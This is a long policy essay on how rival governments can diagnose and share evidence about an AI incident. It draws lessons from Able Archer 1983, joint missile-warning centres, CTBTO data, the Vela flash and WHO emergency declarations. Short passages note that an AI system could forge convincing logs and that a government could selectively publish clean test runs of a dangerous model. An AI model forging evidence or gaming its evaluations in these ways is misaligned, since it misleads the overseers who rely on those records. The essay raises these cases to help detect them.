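Perroots did not have all the relevant information when he gave his advice. On 2 December the National Security Agency reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The flying ban had also been easy to miss, because it ran into a weekend and then the Soviet holiday on 7 November. Perroots wrote that if he had known all this at the time, he was "uncertain what advice I would have given". Two intelligence officials who answered his memo found it paradoxical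 that he believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons.

If Perroots had known more about the aircraft but nothing about what Soviet commanders feared, he might have recommended an alert. KGB analysts had predicted that NATO would attack from an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO forces were simulating that week. Soviet commanders would have seen a real American alert at that stage as strong evidence of an attack. They would probably have armed more aircraft, and American officers would then have had to interpret that.

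### How Washington interpreted the Soviet fear

Oleg Gordievsky, an officer at the KGB's London station who was secretly working for the British, told them that Moscow was growing afraid of a Western attack. By March 1984 British officials had taken the matter to Washington, where it was badly received. The British ambassador called on Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, but was unclear about the events, and the aide who knew them best was abroad. The American official who briefed Eagleburger later said he had aimed to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the British only wanted Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles.

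In a joint estimate in May 1984, the American intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda and argued that a leadership expecting an attack would have put far more than a few air units on alert. They repeated the conclusion in August.

The Advisory Board later found several faults in this reasoning. The analysts admitted that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions, but still wrote confidently about its intentions. They assumed that units they had no information about were not on alert. They also explained each Soviet action separately, by its own military or political purpose, which can hide a pattern. If five independent actions are each twice as probable under real fear as under business as usual, all five together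 are 32 times as probable.

William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a different view in June 1984. He pointed out that many of the Soviet measures were expensive. For example, the army had kept its trucks back from the harvest, and factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks. Measures that hurt the Soviet economy were better evidence of fear than propaganda, which is cheap whether or not the fear is real. Reagan called the events "really scary". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack because he knew how preposterous the idea was, but Soviet leaders didn't have his knowledge of American intentions.

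Gordievsky escaped to the West in 1985 and gave a fuller account of RYaN, along with KGB documents. He had never believed in the threat. Because he knew nothing of the air alert, his account and the radio intercepts were largely independent evidence that something unusual had happened, but neither came from anyone in the Soviet leadership.

Perroots's 1989 memo prompted the Advisory Board's inquiry, which drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The Board concluded in 1990 that the Soviet fear had been real, though it found the depth of concern about Able Archer itself hard to judge. It mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to set out each major explanation in full and rate both how probable it was and how much damage would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. In 1984 the explanations would have been propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin,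 and real fear of a first strike. An analyst could reasonably have ranked real fear as the least probable and still have told the president to plan for it, because wrongly rejecting it would have been by far the most dangerous mistake.

The Board's report was not public until the National Security Archive (2015) published it after a twelve-year effort. The State Department published Perroots's memo in its official history in February 2021, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The volume went offline in 2022 and returned without the memo in January 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. The State Department said courts had upheld the government's refusal to release the original. The Archive reposted the missing pages in November 2025.

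### The case that the danger was real

Nate Jones, who led the National Security Archive's work on the subject, argues that Soviet officials feared Able Archer might be a real attack. The best evidence is that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to air units and grounded aircraft for a week, which they had previously done only in crises. They also hid many of these steps, according to the Board. A government that wanted to frighten Western voters with talk of war would have had little reason to hide them, though some American analysts believed that Moscow wanted the West to notice.

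Soviet military writing supports the same conclusion. In February 1984 a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff printed an analysis of NATO's 1983 exercises by a Colonel Levadov, who wrote that it had been "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for large-scale aggression. The National Security Archive has published the analysis. On 11 November 1983, the day the alert ended according to the Board, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares".

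This case lacks a document in which any Soviet leader expected an attack that week. Levadov wrote about a year of exercises, and ministers often give speeches about vigilance. All but one of the documents in Jones's 2016 collection are Western. The Board had no original Soviet documents and interviewed no Soviet officials, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) noted.

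### The case that Soviet leaders never expected an attack

Miles found an accurate outline of Able Archer in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers had written it before the exercise took place, and added that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A Czechoslovak report covered the exercise in little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. A Soviet General Staff officer recalled that his side monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits hourly and expected to recognise a real order.

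Records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, also support Miles. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. The party leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and could have summoned advisers to his bedside, but his security staff remembered no such visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, said that it never discussed the exercise.

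Miles also argues that nobody would have launched missiles because of RYaN. In October 1983 Kryuchkov said that the central decisions about the programme had not yet been made, and the KGB and its partners did not finish the list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's chief of foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time.

The evidence in this case has gaps too. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and allied officers may not have known what Soviet air commanders believed. Many of the witnesses spoke years later and had reason to deny that they had panicked. Gordievsky says that on 8 or 9 November he saw a telegram reporting an alert at American bases. Miles doubts this, partly because KGB officers in Washington did not remember the telegram, but the Board said it was sent to posts in Western Europe, so those officers may not have received it. Miles also thinks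 that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would be strange if the Soviets expected a nuclear strike. That argument fails if the Board is right that the alert ended on 11 November.

Miles first wrote about the 1983 war scare before the release of Perroots's memo, which reported nuclear preparations in Poland. A month after the release, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) still called the scare a myth.

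### What the alert reveals about Soviet beliefs

On present evidence, Miles has the better case about the Politburo and the Archive has the better case about the air force. Both can be right, because a commander can take precautions against something he thinks very unlikely. Suppose that being caught with unarmed aircraft would have been 500 times as bad as needlessly arming some of them for a week. Arming them would then have made sense if the chance of an attack was above 1/501, or about 0.2%. So the alert shows that somebody thought the chance of an attack was worth guarding against, but it doesn't show that anybody expected one.

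Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, welcomes Miles's correction but asks how severe a test Able Archer was, since Soviet observers knew it as an annual event. The same two governments might have handled a less familiar event worse, so the episode is limited evidence about the safety of nuclear weapons. Torigian also warns against using American archives to establish what foreign leaders thought.

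Even a mistaken belief about a rival's fear can change policy. On 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should assure them it had no such plans. Torigian says this belief helped move Reagan towards a steadier relationship with Moscow. McFarlane, however, said in 1988 that Reagan had long planned to build up American strength before negotiating.

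### Why lists of warning signs tend to confirm the fear behind them

RYaN's collectors had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Gordievsky said that the London station ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 the station sent reports that he later thought might have added to Moscow's fear. Officers in Moscow could take these reports as independent confirmation, although their own instructions had prompted the reporting. The Board called this a self-reinforcing cycle.

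Long lists of signs also produce false alarms. If each of 292 signs has a 5% probability of appearing in an ordinary week, about 15 will appear each week on average. Hospitals hold blood drives and officials work late for many reasons, so collectors would have to count how often each sign appears when nothing is wrong. They would also have to report the signs they looked for and did not find.

An exercise makes the problem worse because its designers try to imitate a real operation. According to Gordievsky, KGB officers had decided by March 1983 that Able Archer would be excellent cover for an attack. After that, almost any message about releasing nuclear weapons would fit their theory, and the more realistic the exercise, the better the fit. To tell a drill from a disguised attack, they needed evidence that a drill would not produce, such as real warheads leaving storage. Rupp's reports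 from inside NATO were useful for this reason.

States are also poor judges of how their routines look to other states. American officers saw Able Archer as a harmless exercise with an uncontroversial script, and Perroots later found it hard to convince decision-makers that anyone could have reacted seriously to it. Soviet commanders could have made the same mistake about their own alert, since a squadron armed to survive a first strike looks much like one armed to launch one.

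Governments that list the signs of a runaway AI system will face the same difficulty. In the bank case, engineers told to look for machines that connect at odd hours will find some, and a rival's cyber drill will produce many of the signs of an attack.

### Notice of exercises and launches after 1983

By spring 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defence secretary, wrote that another exercise, Night Train 84, could show strength but could also look like an intention to use nuclear weapons. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from the 7 November holiday, because Soviet activity would always be hard to interpret when the two coincided.

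Formal agreements to give advance notice followed. The 1986 Stockholm Document committed 35 states in Europe and North America to give 42 days' notice of large military activities, generally those with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. In 1989 they added 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Able Archer probably wasn't responsible for all of these agreements, since two months before the exercise governments had already agreed to hold the Stockholm talks.

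These rules might not have prevented the misunderstanding either. A command post exercise without troops in the field falls below the Stockholm thresholds and is not a missile launch. The Board described Able Archer as an "annual, announced" exercise, so Soviet officers already knew it was coming, but they had no explanation of why the messages had changed. A useful notice would therefore give the date and describe what will look different this time.

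### Steps a government can take

A government can ask a few officials to describe its recent conduct using only what the rival could have seen. They should pay most attention to anything new, hidden or badly timed. In the bank case, they might notice that their cyber forces are holding an annual drill that week, that it includes cutting foreign connections for the first time, and that nobody has told the other government. The officials who planned the drill are the wrong people to ask, because they already know it is harmless.

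Governments can also use a third party that hears from both sides. Britain was well placed to do this in 1984 because it belonged to NATO and had an agent in the KGB. Its warning failed partly because Washington suspected its motives and partly because the wrong person delivered it. Rivals should choose an intermediary before a crisis, preferably a state with no stake in their quarrel. The intermediary should send the expert who knows the evidence. During the bank intrusion, a third country with the same intruder in its own banks could check each government's account against its own logs.

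Finally, officials should record the rival's reading separately from their own, so that they do not unconsciously replace it with what they would think in the rival's place. State A's record of the bank intrusion might look like this:

| Question | State A's reading | State B's reading, as State A understands it | Basis for the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the intruder? | Probably criminals | Possibly State A's cyber forces | State B has asked twice about the annual drill |
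| Why did State A close two data centres? | To contain the intruder | Perhaps to protect them before an attack | A guess, since State B has said nothing |
| Why did State B stop sharing logs? | It may be hiding its own involvement | Sharing them would expose its defences | Its officials told a third country |

The last column separates statements from guesses. State A can read its guesses to State B over a line such as the planned US-China incident channel and ask for corrections, leaving out anything that would expose a secret source. State B may not answer honestly, so State A should keep its own estimate and record the answer next to it.

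## Sharing evidence between rival states

A government that asks its rival about an event may get a false answer or none, even when both would gain from the truth. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon studied a similar puzzle about war. War destroys things both sides value, so two rational states should prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises Fearon's two reasons they may still fight. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by misrepresenting them. The two may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

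Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both think State A has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, and both should prefer any split that gives State A between 30 and 70. But suppose State A has a secret weapon and puts its chances at 80%, while State B puts State A's chances at 30%. State A now expects 80 − 20 = 60 from a war, so it wants at least 60. State B expects 70 − 20 = 50, so it will concede at most 50, and no split satisfies both. State A could reveal the weapon, but State B might then build a defence against it. State B also has reason to doubt a claim made without proof, because State A would gain by claiming to have such a weapon even if it had none.

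Evidence about an AI event raises the same problems. In the bank case, a government whose own hackers were responsible might edit its logs to blame criminals. An innocent government also has reason to withhold its logs, since they would expose its defences. The rival can promise to use the logs only against the intruder, but nobody can hold it to that promise a year later.

Governments have tried several ways of sharing sensitive evidence:

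| Arrangement | What was shared | Who interpreted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 centre, Colorado | Processed American warning data | Officers of both countries, in one room | Ran as planned for a few weeks |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, Moscow | Processed warning data from both countries | Officers of both countries, in one building | Never opened |
| Nuclear-test-ban network | Raw and processed measurements | Each state separately | Still running |
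| Vela investigation, Washington | Secret evidence within one government | Several panels and agencies | No agreement after more than 40 years |

### The Year 2000 centre in Colorado

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information about missile launches. They had reason to hurry because many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail when 1999 became 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), experts worried that a faulty satellite or radar might show a launch that had not happened, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves.

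The United States and Russia set up the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* reports that eighteen Russian officers worked there with Americans from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. The crews received data from NORAD, the command whose screens had shown a false attack in November 1979.

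For each launch, the crew would learn the time, starting point and direction, the expected time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. A secure telephone line ran to Moscow. If Russia's own warning system malfunctioned, officers there could call their colleagues in Colorado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

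The crews saw real launches on 31 December, when American satellites detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired into Chechnya. According to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999), American officials said the same evening that the firing was part of Russia's war there and had nothing to do with computer faults. The Scuds flew less than 500 km, below the range that the crews were supposed to monitor. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reported that nobody detected an unexpected launch anywhere that night. The centre showed that officers of both countries could keep watch together, but they never had to resolve an ambiguous alarm.

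All the electronic data came from the American side. Russia could add information by telephone but would not connect its own system, and some analysts thought it wanted to hide how far that system had decayed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, later objected that a permanent centre would be ineffective because Russians might not believe American data. The United States could leave its own launches off the screen during a real attack, so an empty screen would be little better as evidence than a spoken denial.

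Russia could have partly tested the feed by checking whether it showed the Scuds that Russia knew it had fired. But a feed that was accurate about Scuds could still be false on the day of an attack. The Cato Institute preferred helping Russia repair its own warning satellites, and Steinbruner supported a plan for the two countries to build and operate a pair of satellites together. Either would have given Russia evidence it did not have to take on trust. With an AI event, a government could similarly give its rival a test to run, which would be more convincing than a report of the result.

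### Why the Moscow centre never opened

On 4 June 2000, Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. This time both countries would supply data. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement* (White House, 2000), an American and a Russian head would run the centre with equal rights. The two countries would first share data on long-range missiles and most space rockets, and later add shorter-range missiles and other countries' missiles. Each side would process its data before sharing them and would not reveal which sensor they came from.

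One of the centre's tasks was the "efficient resolution of possible ambiguous situations", which is very close to a joint diagnosis. The two governments agreed on details such as having signs inside the fence in English and Russian, but they left the procedure for this task to a later commission.

They also postponed decisions about taxes and liability for damages, and agreed that construction could not begin until they had settled liability. Russia then insisted that the United States pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the building work, according to a Pentagon official cited by Fox News. The Bush administration took office in January 2001 and put the project under review. By June the building was abandoned, and teenagers were reportedly drinking there. That year, a fire cut Russia's contact with its warning satellites. Reports differed on whether full contact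 returned within a day or took four, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System*. If the centre had been open, it could have given Russia another source of data during the outage.

A dispute over taxes and liability probably delayed the centre long enough for a more serious quarrel over missile defence to stop it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, attributes the failure to the first dispute. But the two governments settled the same questions for a more contentious project in autumn 2006, so they could have settled them for the centre if they had cared enough. By April 2007, Russian officials were linking the centre to an American plan to base ten missile interceptors in Poland. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reported that they did not want to reveal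 details of their warning system to a country building missile defences nearby.

Steinbruner doubted that the centre would have helped in a crisis anyway. The two sides would have reported a missile's direction to the nearest degree, without stating a margin of error. For a missile that flies a quarter of the way round the Earth, a difference of one degree moves the point of impact by about 110 km. A Russian officer whose own radar showed a slightly different direction could not easily have told whether the cause was rounding, a fault or deception. This uncertainty would hardly matter on an ordinary day, but in a confrontation it could make both sides more suspicious.

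Steinbruner proposed that the United States and Russia simultaneously share their full sensor output and the software that interpreted it. This would have revealed some American secrets and ended the United States' ability to launch a surprise attack on Russia. His diagnosis of the problem is persuasive, but the two governments were unlikely to accept his solution when they could not agree on customs duties. American officials wanted to start with limited data and expand in stages. Some Russians preferred to start with detailed data about a third country that worried both sides, such as Iran. Rivals in AI could try the same approach by exchanging evidence about criminal groups before exchanging any about their own companies.

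### Shared measurements and separate verdicts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates collecting evidence from judging it. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Members receive automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, and a version checked by analysts within two days, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Vibrations and sound can show where an event happened and may show that it was an explosion. Only radioactive traces can prove that it was nuclear, and the wind may take weeks to carry them to a station.

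The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* gives every member equal access to raw and processed data and leaves "final judgements" about an event to the states. The treaty's data centre still screens out events that appear natural, using criteria agreed in advance, and scores each event on how well it meets them. A state can also ask the centre to apply the state's own criteria. Rivals can therefore argue about the criteria in peacetime, and neither has to accept the other's verdict.

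In February 2026, an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons, including on 22 June 2020. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded the same day, saying the network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (quoted in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026, by JIIA, a Japanese research institute). Eleven days later, he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify nuclear explosions, which is about 500 tonnes of TNT. The CTBTO (2026) concluded that the data alone could not establish their cause.

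The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first might have thought the instruments recorded nothing. Someone reporting to a rival should say what the instruments recorded and the smallest event they could have identified.

The size of the tremor could not settle the matter either, because DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. Doing this in rock can reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a wave pattern that could fit an explosion. But an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, especially when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

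The shared data did narrow the dispute. The station in Kazakhstan that recorded the events belongs to the CTBTO's network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), so other governments did not have to trust Washington that something had happened and could concentrate on the cause. Inspections under the treaty might help establish the cause, but members can use them only once the treaty is in force, and nine more states must ratify it first, including the United States and China. Similarly, network traffic between two countries' banks could show that an AI agent crossed a border, but not why. To find out why, investigators would probably need access to the agent.

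### The Vela flash of 1979

Governments can disagree about an event even when they have no rival to deceive. Early on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a short, intense flash and then a longer one. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and later data had confirmed every one as a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, alone or together.

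But there were also reasons for doubt. The satellite's two light sensors gave readings in an unusual ratio, and the satellite was more than two years past its intended lifetime. Aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes how the experts divided. In October, scientists advising the CIA found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion, and one of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, would have bet two to one that it was one. Garwin then joined a White House panel, which concluded in May 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear. The panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and that sunlight had reflected off particles thrown out by the impact.

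Many government scientists rejected the panel's conclusion. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the chance of a single meteoroid producing such a signal was less than one in a hundred billion, and one of its senior officials called the panel's report a "whitewash". The Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. The CIA put the probability of a test at over 90%, according to *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 meeting of former officials.

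The panel had heard from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory, so missing evidence only partly explains the disagreement. The groups may also have been answering different questions. Jerry Mullins, a former weapons analyst, recalled asking the panel's chairman, Jack Ruina, why the panel had not listed probabilities that added up to one. Ruina replied that his job was to see whether there was any explanation "other than a nuclear explosion". Another member, Richard Muller, denied that Ruina was speaking for the rest of the panel. If Mullins remembered correctly, the panel could have been right that another explanation was possible, and the CIA could also have been right that a nuclear test was more probable.

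The meteoroid calculation is also weak because, even if a meteoroid was extremely improbable, the ageing satellite might have produced a false signal in a way nobody had listed. The panel allowed for this by including unexplained events, which it called "zoo events". To compare the likelihood of a test with that of all the alternatives, analysts would have needed to estimate how likely zoo events were too.

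Politics may also have influenced the result. Confirming an Israeli test could have endangered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which Carter had helped to negotiate six months earlier. Muller called it laughable to suggest that these scientists had yielded to pressure. John Despres, a CIA official at the time, thought pressure was unnecessary because the evidence fell short of what the White House would have required before acting. If so, the two camps had no practical reason to keep working until they agreed.

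Later work favours a nuclear test. Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright reanalysed the flash in 2017 and found a meteoroid much less likely than people had assumed. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) added evidence from radioactive traces and underwater sound that made a small nuclear test plausible. John Deutch, a senior energy official in 1979, still thought 40 years later that there had been no test, and several of the main studies remain secret. Two rival governments should therefore write down the question they want to answer before exchanging evidence, and ask for the probability of every explanation, including "something else".

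### What states could share about an AI event

Evidence about an AI event consists mostly of computer files, which are easy to copy and alter. In the bank case, a government could offer its rival several kinds:

| Evidence | What it could help to settle | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the intrusion | Whether the same program is in both countries, and when it arrived | Which machines the defenders watch, how fast they react, and customers' data |
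| Results of tests on a suspected model | Whether the model behaves like the intruder when given a similar task | The model's abilities, and the tests its developer uses |
| Supervised reading of files on site | Whether the full logs support the government's summary | Whatever the visitors remember, and what their questions reveal about their own suspicions |
| Complete files, given to a neutral examiner | A few questions agreed beforehand, such as whether one account controlled the intruder in both countries | Everything, but only to the examiner |

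Standard tools can reduce what logs expose. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file into a short string of characters that identifies it, because even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. If both countries get the same string from the intruder's program, they know they have the same program without sending each other anything else. They should exchange the strings at the same moment, since whoever went second could copy the first one's answer. The comparison fails if the intruder rewrites itself on every machine, in which case engineers have to compare its behaviour.

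Hashes don't protect short items well. The older internet address system allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a rival could hash them all and look for a match. A better cryptographic method for comparing lists of such items is *private set intersection*, which lets two parties find the entries they have in common without revealing the others.

A government can also send its rival the fingerprint of its complete log on Monday and keep the log itself. If it shows the rival the log on Thursday, the rival can check that the log has not changed since Monday. The fingerprint does not prove that the log was accurate on Monday, but it stops a government from rewriting its evidence after learning what the other side knows.

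Test results are more convincing if the receiving government chooses the tests, because the model's owner then has less chance to prepare for them. The owner also has to show that the tested model is the one that was running during the incident. A fingerprint of the model's weights, recorded before the incident, would help.

Under supervised reading, two or three foreign experts could study the files in a closed room without phones and take away only notes that both sides had approved. Companies can let outsiders into sensitive systems, as OpenAI did with independent investigators in 2026, but a rival government's experts would be much harder to accept. A neutral examiner avoids that problem, though the two governments would have to choose one before a crisis, as they would an intermediary. Like the test-ban data centre, the examiner could apply each government's own criteria to the combined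 files and return only the results.

Researchers have mostly studied the related problem of how one state can check that another is keeping a promise about AI, such as a limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It finds that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

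For now, two governments would have to depend mainly on files, interviews and visits. The six layers are also meant for AI projects that use large numbers of advanced chips, so an intruder running on a few rented servers could escape them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a near miss could bring rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Officials who had already drafted rules for site visits could propose them while both governments were still willing to cooperate.

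### Signs that sharing is failing

A government can mislead a rival with accurate data by releasing only some of it. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 10% of test runs and a harmless one never would. A batch of 20 runs would then be clean about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if the model were dangerous, and always if it were harmless. If the government announces a single batch before running it, a clean result is therefore about eight times as probable if the model is harmless. But a government that secretly ran 20 batches on a dangerous model would have a better than 90% chance of getting at least one clean batch to publish, so its rival would learn almost nothing from that batch.

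Officials should agree in advance on how many tests will be run, and ask afterward how many were. They should also be suspicious if a government shares everything about the first two hours of an event and nothing about the third, or sends only evidence that supports its own reading. There may be an innocent reason, such as protecting a secret sensor. The government can say that it is withholding something, and roughly how much, without saying what it is.

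Evidence that nobody can authenticate is another sign of trouble. The CTBTO adds digital signatures and satellite timestamps to its data so that members can detect tampering on the way from the station. A bank's logs have no such protection that a foreign government would trust. Whoever controls the server can sign a false log, and an AI system could write thousands of convincing log entries in minutes. Officials should be wary of screenshots or summaries sent in place of original files, and of clocks that don't match.

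The best check is a record of the same moment kept outside the suspected government's control. For example, a connection between banks in two countries should leave a log entry at each end. If State A's log shows a connection at 3:12 a.m. and State B's does not, at least one log is incomplete or false. A telecoms company in a third country may be able to show which.

A channel can also close when relations worsen, which is when the two sides need it most. Russia withdrew from the plan for the Year 2000 centre in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and resumed talks only in late summer. The delay did little harm because nobody needed the centre until December. In the bank case, one night without contact could be too long. Early signs that a channel is closing may include slower or less detailed replies and diplomats replacing engineers on calls.

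Two governments can exchange a routine technical message every day, so that both notice within hours if the channel closes. They can also agree to announce and explain any suspension, since an unexplained silence during an incident could look like preparation for an attack. Sending the data to other countries as well would make the arrangement harder to shut down. The test-ban treaty, for example, has 187 signatories, and its data centre in Vienna keeps supplying both sides when two of them quarrel.

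## Choosing who gives the verdict and by what rule

Two governments that have shared their evidence may still disagree about how dangerous an event is. They can each keep their own verdict, as the members of the test-ban treaty do, or they can ask someone else for one. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives verdicts on outbreaks. Since 2009 its Director-General has declared nine international health emergencies. Critics called one of them an overreaction and said others were declared far too late. The Director-General declared one against the advice of most of the WHO's expert advisers.

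### How WHO declares an emergency

The rules come from WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which bind nearly every state. An event must meet three criteria: it is extraordinary, it puts other states at risk because the disease could spread across borders, and it may require a coordinated international response. None of the criteria sets a numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of cases.

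The procedure has seven steps:

1. A government assesses an unusual event on its territory. It asks whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether the disease could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours, as *Global Public Health Security* explains.
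2. WHO can also start from other sources, such as news reports. It must then ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply.
3. If the Director-General thinks the event is an emergency, the next step is to consult the affected state. The two have 48 hours to agree.
4. The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of experts from a standing roster, chosen for that event. At least one of them should be an expert whom the affected state has nominated. If the state agrees that there is an emergency, the committee need only advise on what countries should do. If the state disagrees, the committee also advises on whether there is one.
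5. The affected state presents its views to the committee. It cannot postpone the meeting in order to prepare.
6. The Director-General makes the final decision after considering the state's information, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic.
7. The Director-General announces the decision together with the committee's views, and issues temporary recommendations. These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

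The affected state therefore gets a hearing but has no veto. It also gets some protection if it reports early, because WHO generally doesn't share a government's report with other states until WHO declares an emergency or confirms that the disease has crossed a border.

The nine declarations show how differently the same procedure can run:

| Event | Declared | What the committee advised | Ended |
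|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | In favour | August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In favour | Still in force |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | In favour, unanimously | March 2016 |
| Zika and birth defects | 1 February 2016 | In favour | November 2016 |
| Ebola in Congo | 17 July 2019 | In favour, after three refusals | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | In favour, after a split a week earlier | May 2023 |
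| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Six in favour, nine against | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | In favour | September 2025 |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In favour, but only afterwards | Still in force |

### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

In April 2009 doctors in Mexico and the United States found a new influenza virus, H1N1. The World Health Organization's first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency the same day, 25 April, when only three countries had cases. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* confirms the date.

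Governments then bought large stocks of vaccine, but the illness turned out to be mild for most people. Critics accused WHO of overreacting and suspected an ulterior motive. WHO had kept most committee members' names secret. In 2010 journalists reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic influenza had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs. In 2011 an independent review led by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. WHO now publishes committee members' names.

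Whether the alarm was false depends on what one counts. A later WHO-sponsored study estimated that the pandemic was similar in size to an ordinary influenza season but took more years of life, because more of the dead were under 65. In April 2009 nobody knew how severe the virus would be, so a mild outcome doesn't prove the decision was wrong. The secrecy did more lasting damage, because outsiders could not check whether anyone on the committee would profit from its advice.

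Critics said the World Health Organization declared an emergency too late over Ebola in West Africa. The first patients fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, and by May 2014 the disease had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Margaret Chan, the organization's director-general, declared an emergency on 8 August, when countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

The delay came before anyone convened the committee. The committee first met on 6 August and gave unanimous advice within two days. Only the Director-General can convene it, and Chan had not done so until then. Emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it could anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. A body for AI events would therefore need a rule on who can put a question to it, and either government should probably be able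 to.

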